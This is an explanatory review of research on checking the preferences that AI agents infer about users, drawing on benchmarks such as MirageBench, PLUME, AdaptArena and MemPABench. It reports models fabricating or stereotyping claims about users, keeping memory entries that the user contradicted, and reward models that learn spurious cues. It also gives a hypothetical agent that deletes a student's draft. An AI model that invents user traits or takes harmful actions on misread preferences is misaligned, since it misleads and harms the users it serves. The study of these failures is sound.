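Hou and colleagues also use both tests as training goals. On grocery and tool reviews from Amazon and business reviews from Yelp, ranking quality fell by an average of 6.1% when they left out the grounding goal and 4.3% when they left out the influence goal. These figures may be provisional, since a caption in the paper mentions experiments that the team had not finished. The lists of claims were also very short, averaging 1.0 to 1.2 claims per user, so the results provide little evidence about an agent with twenty components.

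Hou and colleagues point out that the two tests "do not define preference correctness". A false claim can pass both. In the heavy metal example, the tickets were for the user's brother, so the claim that the user likes heavy metal is false. But the claim is grounded, because it disappears if the agent hides the receipt, and it has influence, because the agent picks a different hotel without it. A true claim can also fail the influence test, for example when another claim already leads to the same recommendation.

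The tests are still useful alongside the others. The grounding test can expose a claim that a judge might confirm even though it comes from a stereotype. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, but an agent without them could infer the preferences several times with the example and several times without it, and count how often the claim appears in each case.

The influence test needs a small change when an agent uses it before a real task, because the agent doesn't yet know what the user will choose. The agent can instead plan the booking with and without the component and compare the plans. If both lead to the same hotel, the component doesn't affect this booking, and the agent can save its remaining examples for one that does.

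## Recognising overfitted and spurious preferences

When a component turns out to be wrong, the agent can delete it, narrow it or look for more evidence. The right choice depends on why the component is wrong. The right test also depends on the cause, because some wrong components pass every test on the user's own examples.

The table lists six causes. The three writing components come from PROSE examples published by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) is the source of the claims about an apartment and a partner. The airline example is invented.

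| Cause | Example | Symptom | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail copied from one example | "Include personal details about characters" | Only one example supports it | The user's other examples |
| Topic mistaken for taste | "Highlight internal conflict" | Support depends on the subject | The user's texts on other subjects, or a default draft on the same subject |
| Generic trait | "Be concise and direct" | Nearly every example supports it | Other users' examples |
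| Stereotype | "Lives in a modern, functional apartment" | The only evidence is the user's job, age or background | The same inference with a different job |
| Invention | "Wants a partner who loves adventure" | No example supports it | A request for the evidence, checked by an independent judge |
| Constraint mistaken for a wish | "Prefers economy class" | The user had no other option | Choices made without the constraint |

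The agent can also misapply a true preference, such as applying a liking for emojis to a work email, but then the fault is in how it uses the preference.

### Details and topics from the examples

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues list 26 inferred preference components with a note on each. They label three as overfitted to a specific example: one about characters, "mention geographical context early in a simple manner", and "include metric prefixes explicitly". The last probably came from an article about units of measurement. These are selected examples, so the counts don't show how common each error is.

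Copied details are the easiest errors to catch because the user's next few texts usually lack them. Removing these details seldom changed PROSE's output, so they are easy to underrate. But if the agent keeps the component about characters and the user later asks for a summary of a politician's tax plan, the summary might mention the politician's children.

The components "highlight internal conflict" and "focus on emotional impact and highlight key themes" probably came from the subject of the chat forum posts. People often post on forums about their troubles, so a faithful summary will mention those troubles whatever its writer prefers.

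If the user has summarised other kinds of text, the agent can test the component on those. Otherwise, it can summarise the same post with no preferences and have the judge score both this default summary and the user's. If both score +2 for internal conflict, the post explains the emphasis, and there is no reason to attribute it to the user's taste. If the user's summary scores +2 and the default scores 0, the user probably added the emphasis.

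### Traits that fit almost anyone

The preference "Be concise and direct" is too generic to distinguish one user from another. Most short summaries are fairly concise, so a judge will confirm the component on almost any held-out example, even for a user with quite different tastes.

The remedy is to run the same test on other users' examples and compare the results. Here are some invented figures for the share of texts that confirm each component:

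| Component | This user's texts | Other users' texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise and direct | 95% | 95% | 0 points |
| Use ampersands instead of "and" | 90% | 2% | 88 points |
| End with a question | 60% | 15% | 45 points |

Held-out tests on one user measure how consistent a trait is, so they favour generic traits, which are very consistent. A rule that requires three confirmations out of three would keep "be concise and direct" 86% of the time (0.95³) but "end with a question" only 22% of the time (0.6³), even though ending with a question is a real habit of this user and conciseness isn't specific to them.

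When an agent tests an inferred preference against other users' texts, those texts must come from the same kind of task. If it compares one person's emails to a landlord with another person's birthday messages, "mention repairs" will look like a personal trait. An assistant can't read one customer's mail to test a guess about another, so its developers would need a shared set of texts whose writers agreed to this use, or texts written by language models, which may be less varied than texts written by people.

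A generic component may still be true, since the user may well like concise emails. If the model already writes concisely, the component is redundant and the agent can drop it. But if the model writes long emails, the component is worth keeping even though nearly everyone shares the preference. The agent therefore needs to compare the preference with those of other users, to learn whether it is distinctive, and with its own default drafts, to learn whether following it would change anything.

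The comparison with other users also fails when the users want nearly the same things. In Gao and colleagues' email task for CIPHER, the users' preferences include "clear", "positive" and "respectful". Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that an agent with no preferences already had a PPCM of 0.86 on this task, against 1.57 for an agent with the true ones. One of the task's scores, accuracy, counts a description as correct if it is closer to the right user's preferences than to any other user's. PROSE's descriptions were correct only 1% of the time, although it had the best PPCM of the learning methods (1.10). An empty description was correct 25% of the time, the same as guessing among four users. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suspect that the overlap between users explains these odd accuracy scores.

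### Stereotypes and inventions

A language model that knows little about a user can fill the gaps with what is typical of similar people, or with whatever sounds good. Sun and colleagues built the MirageBench benchmark to measure how often this happens.

MirageBench has 150 invented users, each with a profile of 15 attributes such as diet, pets and living situation. The model being tested receives only three facts, in the user's own words. For example, one user says they work as a software engineer at a startup in Seattle, went rock climbing last weekend and have a cat that knocked over their coffee. The model then performs six tasks for each user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment, with instructions to "be specific and personalized".

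An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picks out every claim that the answer makes about the user and gives it one of four labels:

- *Grounded* claims restate a fact, such as "enjoys rock climbing".
- *Reasonable* claims add one common-sense step. A user who was still watching anime at 4am "might be a night owl".
- *Stereotype* claims rely on a group the user belongs to, as when the model gives a software engineer a modern, functional apartment.
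- *Fabricated* claims have no basis in the facts. From the climbing and the cat, one model concluded that the user wanted to meet someone with a passion for adventure.

The over-inference rate is the share of claims with either of the last two labels:

over-inference rate = (stereotype + fabricated) / all claims

Sun and colleagues tested 12 models from seven families, and the judge labelled 143,616 claims, or about 13 per answer. On average, 41.6% of a model's claims went beyond the evidence. The rate ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. This range is narrow for models of such different ability, which suggests that stronger models alone won't solve the problem. Fabrication (31.1% of claims) was about three times as common as stereotyping (10.5%).

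The task mattered more than the model:

| Task | Grounded | Stereotype | Fabricated | Beyond the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the user's apartment | 15.0% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Write a recommendation letter | 12.0% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Say what stresses the user most | 22.0% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Plan a weekend in a new city | 26.0% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Write a dating profile | 34.0% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
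| Choose a $100 birthday gift | 40.0% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

The abstract gives the highest rate as 59%, but the results tables have 57.8%.

These figures are not a rate of false preferences. The judge labels each claim using only the three facts, so the claim that the engineer lives in a modern apartment counts as over-inference even if it is true. Some tasks also encourage invention. A job, a hobby and a cat are not enough information to describe someone's apartment, and the request for a recommendation letter includes the words "make it convincing". Even "the user is planning a weekend trip" counts as fabricated when the user has just asked for a weekend itinerary. Sun and colleagues therefore call the rate an upper bound for tasks that presuppose a lot about the user. Many of the claims, such as those about furniture or past achievements, are also not preferences.

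The birthday gift case is closest to what an agent does when it buys or books something, and about one claim in four there went beyond the evidence. That is still a high rate if the agent saves the claims and acts on them later.

One human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's answers. The two agreed 95.0% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference, which gives a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.900. Most of their disagreements went the same way. The annotator found over-inference in 14 of the 100 claims that the judge called reasonable, in 94 of the 100 it called stereotypes, in all 100 it called fabricated and in none of those it called grounded. Applied to the average mix of labels, these proportions give

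0.14 × 32.5% + 0.94 × 10.5% + 1.00 × 31.1% ≈ 45.5%

so the judge may have been slightly lenient. With one annotator, it is hard to know which of them was right.

### Telling a stereotype from evidence

A third of the users in MirageBench fit a common stereotype, a third defy one, and the rest are neutral. One user who defies a stereotype is a male kindergarten teacher who knits and has just lifted 500 pounds. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for users who fit a stereotype, 43.9% for neutral users and 37.0% for users who defied one. All 12 models had a higher rate for users who fit a stereotype than for those who defied one.

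The judge is instructed to ignore the true profile when it assigns these labels, so the difference probably comes from the three facts. An ordinary fact fits a stock description of a kindergarten teacher, but a 500-pound lift makes one harder to write.

The agent can test for this by replacing "software engineer" with "nurse", keeping everything else the same, and inferring the preferences again. If the preference for a modern apartment disappears, it came from the job. The grounding test from PROVE-REC could miss this, because a claim that cites the user's job does depend on that evidence, even though the evidence isn't about apartments.

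To guard against invented preferences, the agent can ask for a supporting example when it infers each one. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer from the three facts and explain each inference, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. That is far below 41.6%, but the comparison is rough. The judge recorded whether claims were correct separately from whether the facts supported them, so the two figures may measure different things. The list task also did not push the models to describe an apartment. Still, an agent should probably infer preferences in a separate step, with evidence attached, and avoid extracting them from a letter or profile it has written.

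### Whether a model can check itself

An agent could save money by having the same model both make and check the claims. Sun and colleagues tested this by asking each model to label the claims in its own answers using the same four labels.

Within one model, the self-check was moderately useful. The judge's ratings divided each model's answers into a half with more over-inference and a half with less. In pairs with one answer from each half, the model's own check gave the worse answer a higher over-inference rate at least 75% of the time for eight of the 12 models. The best model, Qwen3.6-plus, reached 83%, and Qwen3-8B reached 58%, when guessing would give 50%. These figures measure only how well the check ranks whole answers. Sun and colleagues couldn't compare individual claims because the model and the judge picked out different sets of them.

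The self-check was misleading for comparing models. Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0% of its own claims as over-inferred, the lowest share of any model, but had the highest rate according to the judge. Kimi K2.5 labelled 58.2%, the highest share, but the judge put its rate at 43.1%, near the middle. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two rates was -0.60, so models that labelled fewer of their own claims as over-inferred tended to have higher rates according to the judge.

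This correlation is uncertain. Its 95% interval (-0.90 to +0.06) includes zero, and several of the models come from the same families. It also depends heavily on two of the weaker models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini. Without them, the published rates give a correlation of only about -0.33 for the remaining ten. Sun and colleagues call the result exploratory and suggest that models differ mainly in how strictly they apply the labels; a lenient model calls nearly everything "reasonable".

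A developer can therefore use a model's self-check to decide which of its answers an independent judge should examine first, but a low self-reported rate is not a reason to choose that model over another.

### Guesses that accumulate in memory

An unsupported claim does more harm if the agent stores it, because later inferences can build on it. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot in which each model kept a memory profile of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles contained an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round and 125.0 after the eighth. For nine of the 12 models, the number grew almost linearly.

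The five models that added the most entries removed only 0.4% to 5% of their entries from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in round 2 and kept it after the user described visiting a big city "for the first time for fun" in round 7. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user had contradicted it.

The pilot used only two personas, and its prompt told the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them. The memory growth was therefore partly a result of the prompt, and some of it was legitimate because each round brought new information. The failure to withdraw contradicted entries is more informative because the prompt explicitly allowed withdrawal in those cases, but two personas offer few chances to observe it. GPT-5.4 nano's memory barely grew, and it dropped about 82% of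 its entries each round, which would lose true preferences along with false ones.

### When every example shares the same cause

A constraint can produce behaviour that looks like a preference. Suppose a user has taken ten flights, all for work, and flew economy each time because their employer doesn't pay for anything else. The inferred preference "Prefers economy class" scores +2 on every flight, for a perfect mean of 2.00.

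Suppose the agent at first thinks it equally likely that the user wants to save money and that the employer requires economy. Each explanation predicts an economy fare with probability 1, so the ten flights multiply the odds between them by

(1 / 1)¹⁰ = 1

and the probability of each stays at 50%. More tests make it less likely that a false component survives by luck, but they do nothing here. The employer's policy is a *confound*, a hidden cause that accounts for the evidence as well as the preference does, and it is present in every example.

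A personal trip could separate the two explanations. Suppose thrifty users book business class on 10% of personal trips and other users on 40%. One business-class booking for a personal trip would then divide the odds that the user is thrifty by four, lowering the probability from 50% to 20%. The agent would do better to look for one personal trip than to test the preference on another 50 work trips.

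The agent can find that booking only if it considers the employer's policy and the record shows who paid. It could list rival explanations for each important component and look for examples where they predict different choices. If there are none, the component remains unconfirmed, no matter how many examples fit it.

### High test scores and failed behaviour

Researchers found the same problem in robots before language models were used to write preference descriptions. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of simulated robot runs. Each comparison recorded which run was better according to a known true reward. They tested the reward models on comparisons from separate runs, then trained robots to maximise the learned reward.

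| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the robot usually approached the person's face from the front, so in most of the data, moving the spoon further in that direction also brought it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The reward model rated this behaviour above successful feeding, so the error was in the reward model rather than in how well the robot had learned to maximise the reward.

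The held-out comparisons didn't reveal the mistake because they came from the same kind of runs as the training data. Higher accuracy on such comparisons didn't reliably lead to better behaviour either. When Tien and colleagues added noise to the comparisons, some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

A booking agent could make a similar mistake. Suppose a user always picks one of the cheaper hotels, but has only ever looked at hotels between €80 and €150 a night. "The cheaper, the better" fits every booking. An agent that searches a thousand listings under this rule may choose a €15 dormitory bed, far outside the price range in which the user's choices support the rule. A language model that follows a written description of the preference probably takes it less far than a robot trained to maximise a reward, but searching many options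 also tends to find extremes. Simulating the agent's top-ranked option before it books would expose the error.

In another of their experiments, a robot succeeded at a feeding task 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe everything that mattered. When the reward model couldn't observe the food on the spoon, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. Yet a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food. So an agent may need some information to infer a preference even if it can carry out the task without that information. For example, an agent can book a flight without knowing who paid for the user's earlier ones, but it needs to know that to tell whether the user chose cheap flights out of thrift or because of company policy.

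The remedies Tien and colleagues tried had mixed results. Removing irrelevant features helped a lot in the reaching task but not in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was relevant. A penalty for straying from the training data made performance worse. The researchers recommend using more varied data and asking the user questions during learning, but their test of asking questions was preliminary.

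*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem "reward confusion" and relates it to a well-known failure in the video game CoinRun. In ordinary levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent can learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin. However many ordinary levels the agent is tested on, the mistake won't show up until it plays one with the coin somewhere else.

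### Separating preferences from mistakes

Even varied examples don't show whether the user wanted what they chose. Someone who books every flight the night before may enjoy being spontaneous, or may keep forgetting and regret the cost. Held-out bookings will match "prefers to book at the last minute" in both cases. An agent that acts on this inferred preference would help the first person but prolong the second person's problem.

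Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem in mathematical form. They describe a person by two things. The reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation, and the planner p turns those values into behaviour, with all the person's skill and mistakes. The observed behaviour π is the result:

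p(R) = π

Suppose the agent knows π perfectly, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation. It still can't work out R, because for any R there is a planner that turns it into π. The late booker might want low fares and plan badly, value nothing and book late by reflex, or hate booking late and reliably choose whatever they hate most. More observations can't rule out any of these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour.

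An obvious response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. Every explanation has to reproduce π. "The person values nothing and does π" contains π and very little else, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of nearly the same length. If -p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

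(-p)(-R) = p(R) = π

and two minus signs have turned everything the person wants into something they want to avoid.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the empty one because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. This is a conjecture, and it is open to objection. A sensible explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce complex behaviour. The same argument may also rule out using simplicity to find physical laws, since "The universe has no laws, and these events happen" reproduces every observation in physics. Few people accept that conclusion. Even if the sensible explanation is the shortest, its opposite is only two minus signs longer, a difference so small that it could depend on the programming language.

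They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people tend to want or how rational they are, which behaviour alone can't supply. In their example, Alice is playing poker and has a strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She calls, matching his bet and ending the hand. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her behaviour in other games might show which explanation is right, but only to an observer who already assumes something about how people pursue their goals.

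In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a few such assumptions are enough for a program to learn a person's biases from data. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to rational or that the program knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. The simulated people in their navigation tasks had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness.

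Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them planned much less accurately than an exact method, and this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah and colleagues conclude that agents need a middle ground between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases.

They also show how a wrong assumption about a bias can backfire. A student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An agent that wrongly assumes the student overvalues short-term pleasure might conclude that they enjoy writing at night, and delete the draft so they can enjoy writing it again.

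Mistakes can also reveal a person's preferences when the observer knows which kind to expect. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with two rewards of different sizes. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the move reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimistic person risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which reveals their preference. An observer who assumed this person was cautious would misread the move.

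Any agent that treats a choice as a preference makes a normative assumption, usually that people want what they choose. It can store that assumption with the inferred preference, as in "books late, assuming the delay is deliberate", so that the user can correct it. Complaints about the fare would be evidence against the assumption, and the agent can also ask the user whether the delay is deliberate. The answer should count for more than another late booking, but Armstrong and Mindermann point to evidence that the order of questions can change what people report about their own values.

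## Measuring whether the checks work

Suppose a developer adds a held-out test to an email assistant, and users like the next batch of emails better. The test may have removed a false preference, or the next batch may simply have been easier to write. To judge a validation method, the developer has to ask three separate questions:

- Is each preference in the description true of the user?
- Does the agent's output follow the description?
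- Did the check improve either of these, compared with the same agent without it?

An agent can correctly believe that a user likes emojis and still write an email without any. It can also please a user while holding a false belief about their preferences, as in the grid example, where an agent that wrongly inferred "likes green" collected the right objects. A check can delete ten false preferences without changing any emails if the agent was already ignoring those preferences.

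### Do better preferences give better output?

An agent that knows more of a user's true preferences should write texts that suit the user better. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used this expectation to test the scores. For each of the nine users in PLUME, they gave every subset of the user's four true preferences, from none to all four, to a separate agent. This made 16 subsets per user and 144 in total. They then calculated how closely the quality of an agent's preferences correlated with the quality of its texts.

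| Score for the text | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with similarity | Correlation with description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 0.01 | -0.11 | -0.21 |
| Edit distance, adjusted for length | -0.09 | -0.35 | -0.39 |
| PPCM | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Similarity is an LLM judge's rating of how close the preferences the agent inferred are to the true ones. Accuracy only checks which user's preferences they are closest to, so an agent that infers one of the four true preferences can score the same as an agent that infers all four. Lower edit distance is better, so a good measure's correlation with it should be close to -1. Similarity's correlation with edit distance is -0.11, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation. Its correlation with PPCM, the judge's score for how well a text shows the true preferences, is 0.73, so it accounts for about 53% of the variation there.

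The last column shows that the length of the description predicts PPCM almost as well as the similarity rating does. No agent in the study received a false preference, so a longer description always contained more true ones. The study shows that PPCM rises when an agent gains true preferences, but it does not test whether PPCM falls when the agent gains false ones. This matters because validation mostly removes false preferences. A follow-up could mix false preferences into each subset and measure whether either score drops.

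### Two haikus and a plain sentence

The two hot dog haikus and the plain sentence from the section on simulation show why edit distance does so badly. A higher BERTScore means that two texts are more alike.

| Pair | Edit distance | BERTScore | PPCM for "use a haiku" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First haiku and second haiku | 17 | 0.27 | +2 and +2 |
| First haiku and plain sentence | 16 | 0.20 | +2 and -2 |
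| Second haiku and plain sentence | 17 | 0.10 | +2 and -2 |

The first haiku and the plain sentence both mention a sausage, a bun and toppings. The second haiku mentions grilled sausage, cheese and street food. Edit distance compares the words but doesn't measure the form, which was the only thing the user asked for. If the first haiku were the user's text, an agent that ignored the preference would score better than one that followed it. A developer who tuned a validation threshold on this score could delete the preference "use a haiku".

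Edit distance did better in PRELUDE, the benchmark Gao and colleagues built for CIPHER, where its correlation with accuracy was -0.43. In that benchmark, the simulated user edits the agent's draft and leaves much of it in place. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had the same users write from scratch, the correlation shrank to -0.09. The measure apparently worked in PRELUDE because the agent had influenced the user's text, which a fair test should prevent.

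### Users who cannot test a method

A test also needs users whose preferences noticeably change the output. In PRELUDE, three of the five summary users want something short or brief, so an agent that confuses two of them can still look right. Other preferences, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway, and "skillful foreshadowing" is too vague to change a summary much. The users also differ widely in difficulty, from one with six demands to one whose only demand is "question answering style".

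The effect shows in the gap in scores between an agent given no preferences and one given the true preferences. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report this gap as 0.62 PPCM points for PRELUDE's emails and 2.91 for PLUME's. The scores in their results tables give 0.71 and 2.86, so PLUME's gap is still about four times as large. On PRELUDE's emails, PROSE scored 1.10 and the two versions of CIPHER scored 1.04 and 1.09, with standard errors between 0.06 and 0.12, so the differences are too small to rank the methods. On PLUME's emails, PROSE scored 1.24 and the better version of CIPHER scored 0.33, with standard errors of 0.07 and 0.05.

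PLUME probably errs in the other direction, by making preferences too easy to detect. Few real people want every email to be blatantly sarcastic and in the third person. The simulated user's prompt also includes the instruction to "heavily emphasize the provided preferences", so each text displays them prominently. A real person's habit may show in only one email out of three. A method that does well on PLUME can find obvious preferences but may still miss subtle ones.

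### One model as user, agent and judge

In PLUME, GPT-4o writes the user's texts and grades the agent's texts. In a quarter of the experiments, it is also the agent. A model might grade texts like its own too generously.

The published scores allow a partial check of whether the judge favoured its own writing. When the agents received the true preferences, the average PPCM was 1.85 for Qwen2.5 7B, 1.82 for both Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o mini, and 1.83 for GPT-4o. These scores show no obvious favouritism, but they are all close to the maximum of 2, which leaves little room for it to appear.

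Shared misunderstandings are harder to rule out. If GPT-4o misunderstands "personification", the simulated user will write according to that misunderstanding, an agent running on GPT-4o will recognise the result as personification, and the judge will approve. Validation adds another step with the same weakness, because the model that inferred a component also decides whether the user's texts confirm it.

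*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured part of this effect. In its benchmark for personal assistants, Gemini-3.8-Flash plays the user, rates the assistant from the user's point of view and also acts as the judge. On a sample of 418 test sessions, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the user's ratings. When a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the same sessions, the correlation was 0.71. Some of the original agreement therefore probably came from using the same model as user and judge, but most of it remained when the judge changed.

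Scoring by fixed rules, where possible, avoids the problem. In PICK UP, for example, a program calculates both the points and the overlap, so no language model grades anything. Writing has no such rules, so a second judge or human readers must grade it.

### What 16 people preferred

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked sixteen people, three of them machine learning researchers, to choose between pairs of texts that the agents wrote at the end of learning. The texts covered four of PLUME's nine users, with five runs for each, giving 20 pairs per comparison.

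The agent given both a PROSE description and the user's earlier texts beat an agent given only the earlier texts 69.4% of the time, and beat CIPHER 91.8% of the time. (The paper calls the winner "PLUME+ICL", but PLUME is the benchmark, so this must be a slip for PROSE.) The three methods rank in the same order on PPCM, which is some reassurance about the GPT-4o judge.

The study didn't isolate the effect of validation, because no one saw texts from a version of PROSE without it. The 69.4% reflects everything that went into the description, including the prompts and the refinement loop. A direct test would have readers compare texts from the same agent with the check on and off. Since validation raised PPCM by less than two percentile points, many of those pairs would look alike, and 16 readers would probably be too few to detect a difference. The preferences also belonged to invented users,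 so nobody judged whether an agent had understood their own preferences.

### Descriptions against raw examples

The obvious rival to a validated description is no description at all, just the user's earlier texts to imitate. On average this beat PROSE (1.37 against 1.07), and the two together scored 1.49, but the results differ a lot by model:

| Model | Earlier texts | PROSE description | Both |
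|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.42 | 0.67 | 1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.40 | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.36 | 1.08 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.57 |

Adding the description to the examples did not help the smallest model and may have hurt it slightly, but it raised GPT-4o's score by 0.25 points. Poor descriptions probably distract an agent that already has good examples to copy, so a description is worth including only if it is fairly accurate.

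With GPT-4o, examples worked best for users who wanted a distinctive format, such as a tweet, and descriptions worked best for tone, such as "be sharply critical". It therefore makes sense to deploy an agent that has both. But Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested that combination only with validation switched on, so we don't know how much validation helps such an agent. The benefit could be smaller than with descriptions alone, because good examples may stop the agent from following a false component of the description.

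### Failure to infer and failure to use

Three benchmarks from 2026 test agents that act, and each includes a condition in which the agent receives the true preference. Errors in that condition can't come from a wrong guess about the user.

In Preference-Based Planning, a benchmark from the EMNLP 2026 conference, the agent is a household robot in a simulated home. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken*, defined 290 preferences and built 5,000 test cases. In each case, the robot sees three unlabelled demonstrations of the user's behaviour and then gets a vague instruction in a new scene. The main experiments cover preferences about placement, such as fruit on the bed, and about order, such as washing before cooking. The table gives the errors for GPT-5.5, which read the demonstrations as text:

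| What the planner works from | Error, placement | Error, order |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrations alone | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| A preference it first infers and writes down | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| The true preference | 0.14 | 9.77 |

The error is the edit distance between the robot's plan and the correct one, which averages about 16 actions for placement and 36 for order. Edit distance makes more sense here than in writing because the robot chooses from a small set of actions, and the scoring ignores the order of interchangeable objects unless the preference is about order.

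Xu and colleagues conclude that agents fail mainly at inferring preferences rather than at planning. The table supports this for placement, where 2.27 of the 2.41 errors that remain after the model writes down its guess disappear when it gets the true preference. For order, only 2.71 of 12.48 disappear. Even a perfect validation method could remove just over a fifth of the order errors, because the model plans long sequences badly even with the true preference.

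The first row also exaggerates the value of writing the preference down, because the prompt for that condition doesn't mention preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro, working from video, had an overall error of 16.62 in that condition. When the prompt told it to work out the preference silently, its error was 10.14, and writing the preference down reduced it only to 8.19.

A second experiment measured how well the models could guess preferences without evidence. GPT-5.5 named the right placement preference 92% of the time with the demonstrations and 82% without them, so its success there mostly reflects common sense about where things go. For order preferences, the demonstrations raised its accuracy from 19% to 78%, so that result mostly reflects learning about the user. The models also chose from a supplied list of possible preferences, which an agent working for a real person wouldn't have.

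### Web agents in AdaptArena

*ADAPTARENA* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 480 tasks in working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and a map site. In a typical task, the agent must find the travel time between two places without being told how the user travels. It has to infer this from the user's history, where an earlier session might show a preference for cycling. Half of the tasks depend on one preference and half on two.

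There are ten invented users with twelve preferences each, and one past session for each preference. For every task, the agent retrieves the two sessions that seem most relevant. A small model, GPT-5-nano, infers a preference from the screenshots, and the model under test then does the task. These are the success rates for Gemini-3-Pro, the best of the six models:

| What the agent knows about the user | Tasks completed |
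|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.71% |
| Preferences inferred from two past sessions | 15.62% |
| All twelve true preferences | 68.33% |
| Only the true preferences the task needs | 82.92% |

On the percentile scale, this agent reaches about 11% with inferred preferences. Two people from outside the project looked at 60 of the past sessions and identified the preference in 86% of cases on average, so the evidence was there to find. The drop from 82.92% to 68.33% is also a warning for validation, because every preference in the longer list was true but the agent sometimes applied one that was irrelevant to the task.

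Shin and colleagues also measured the stages in between. The search found a relevant session for 72% of the tasks. An LLM judge decided that Gemini-3-Pro's behaviour matched the user's preference in 28% of tasks, or 133, and the agent completed 63 of those. It completed 75 tasks in total, so the judge found no match in the other 12. A completed task is therefore imperfect evidence that the agent understood the user.

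The judge reads what the agent did, not the preference it inferred. If an agent infers the right preference but clicks the wrong button, the judge may wrongly record a failure to infer the preference. Still, the judge's verdicts agree fairly well with human ones. On 90 episodes, its agreement with two human annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.80 and 0.87, compared with 0.93 between the annotators. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, but they didn't know which model they were judging or what the judge had decided.

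An agent can appear to understand a user's preference when it is only guessing. In one set of tasks, the preference was whether the user saves products to a wishlist or puts them in the cart. The search found the relevant session for only 5% of these tasks, yet the agent's behaviour matched the preference in 63%. Nearly all the matches must therefore come from tasks where the agent never saw the relevant session, and random guessing between the two options would match half the time. Shin and colleagues nonetheless read the result as good use of the preference once the agent has found it.

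In the best control, agents received the history of a different user, chosen for having conflicting preferences. Gemini-3-Pro's success rate fell from 15.62% with the right user's history to 7.50%, about the same as with no history. The gain from history therefore came from information about the right user, not from seeing how the websites work.

### Preferences about how to help

MemPABench (Li and colleagues, October 2026) covers preferences about how the assistant behaves, such as whether it should ask before sending a message or explain its reasoning. Its four simulated users are based on television characters, with their names and workplaces changed. Each user has 14 preferences for work and 14 for personal life. The assistant has to learn these preferences from the user's reactions over 99 sessions spanning four months, and five of the preferences change during that time.

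Disguising the characters made the preferences harder to predict without any sessions. A model given the character a user came from predicted 53.2% of them. Given the disguised profile instead, it predicted 46.4%, close to the 45.2% expected from random choice.

Li and colleagues tested four models (GPT-5.6-Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) with four memory systems. After the last session, each assistant had to choose the right setting for every preference:

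| Memory | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.2% |
| No memory | 49.6% |
| Three systems that search stored records | 49.9% to 50.0% |
| A text file that the assistant reads in full | 59.2% |
| The true preference | 99.0% |

The assistant scored 59.2% with the file and 49.6% with no memory, so the file added only 9.6 points out of a possible 49.4. The other three systems added almost nothing, because their searches retrieved the topics of earlier sessions, not the user's reactions. Only 7 of 334 sampled prompts from these systems contained a preference that applied, compared with 60 of 111 for the file.

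The file also caused a new kind of error. When a user wanted different things at work and at home, assistants with the file often applied a rule from one context in the other. They got both contexts right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for assistants with no memory. An average over all preferences would not show this drop.

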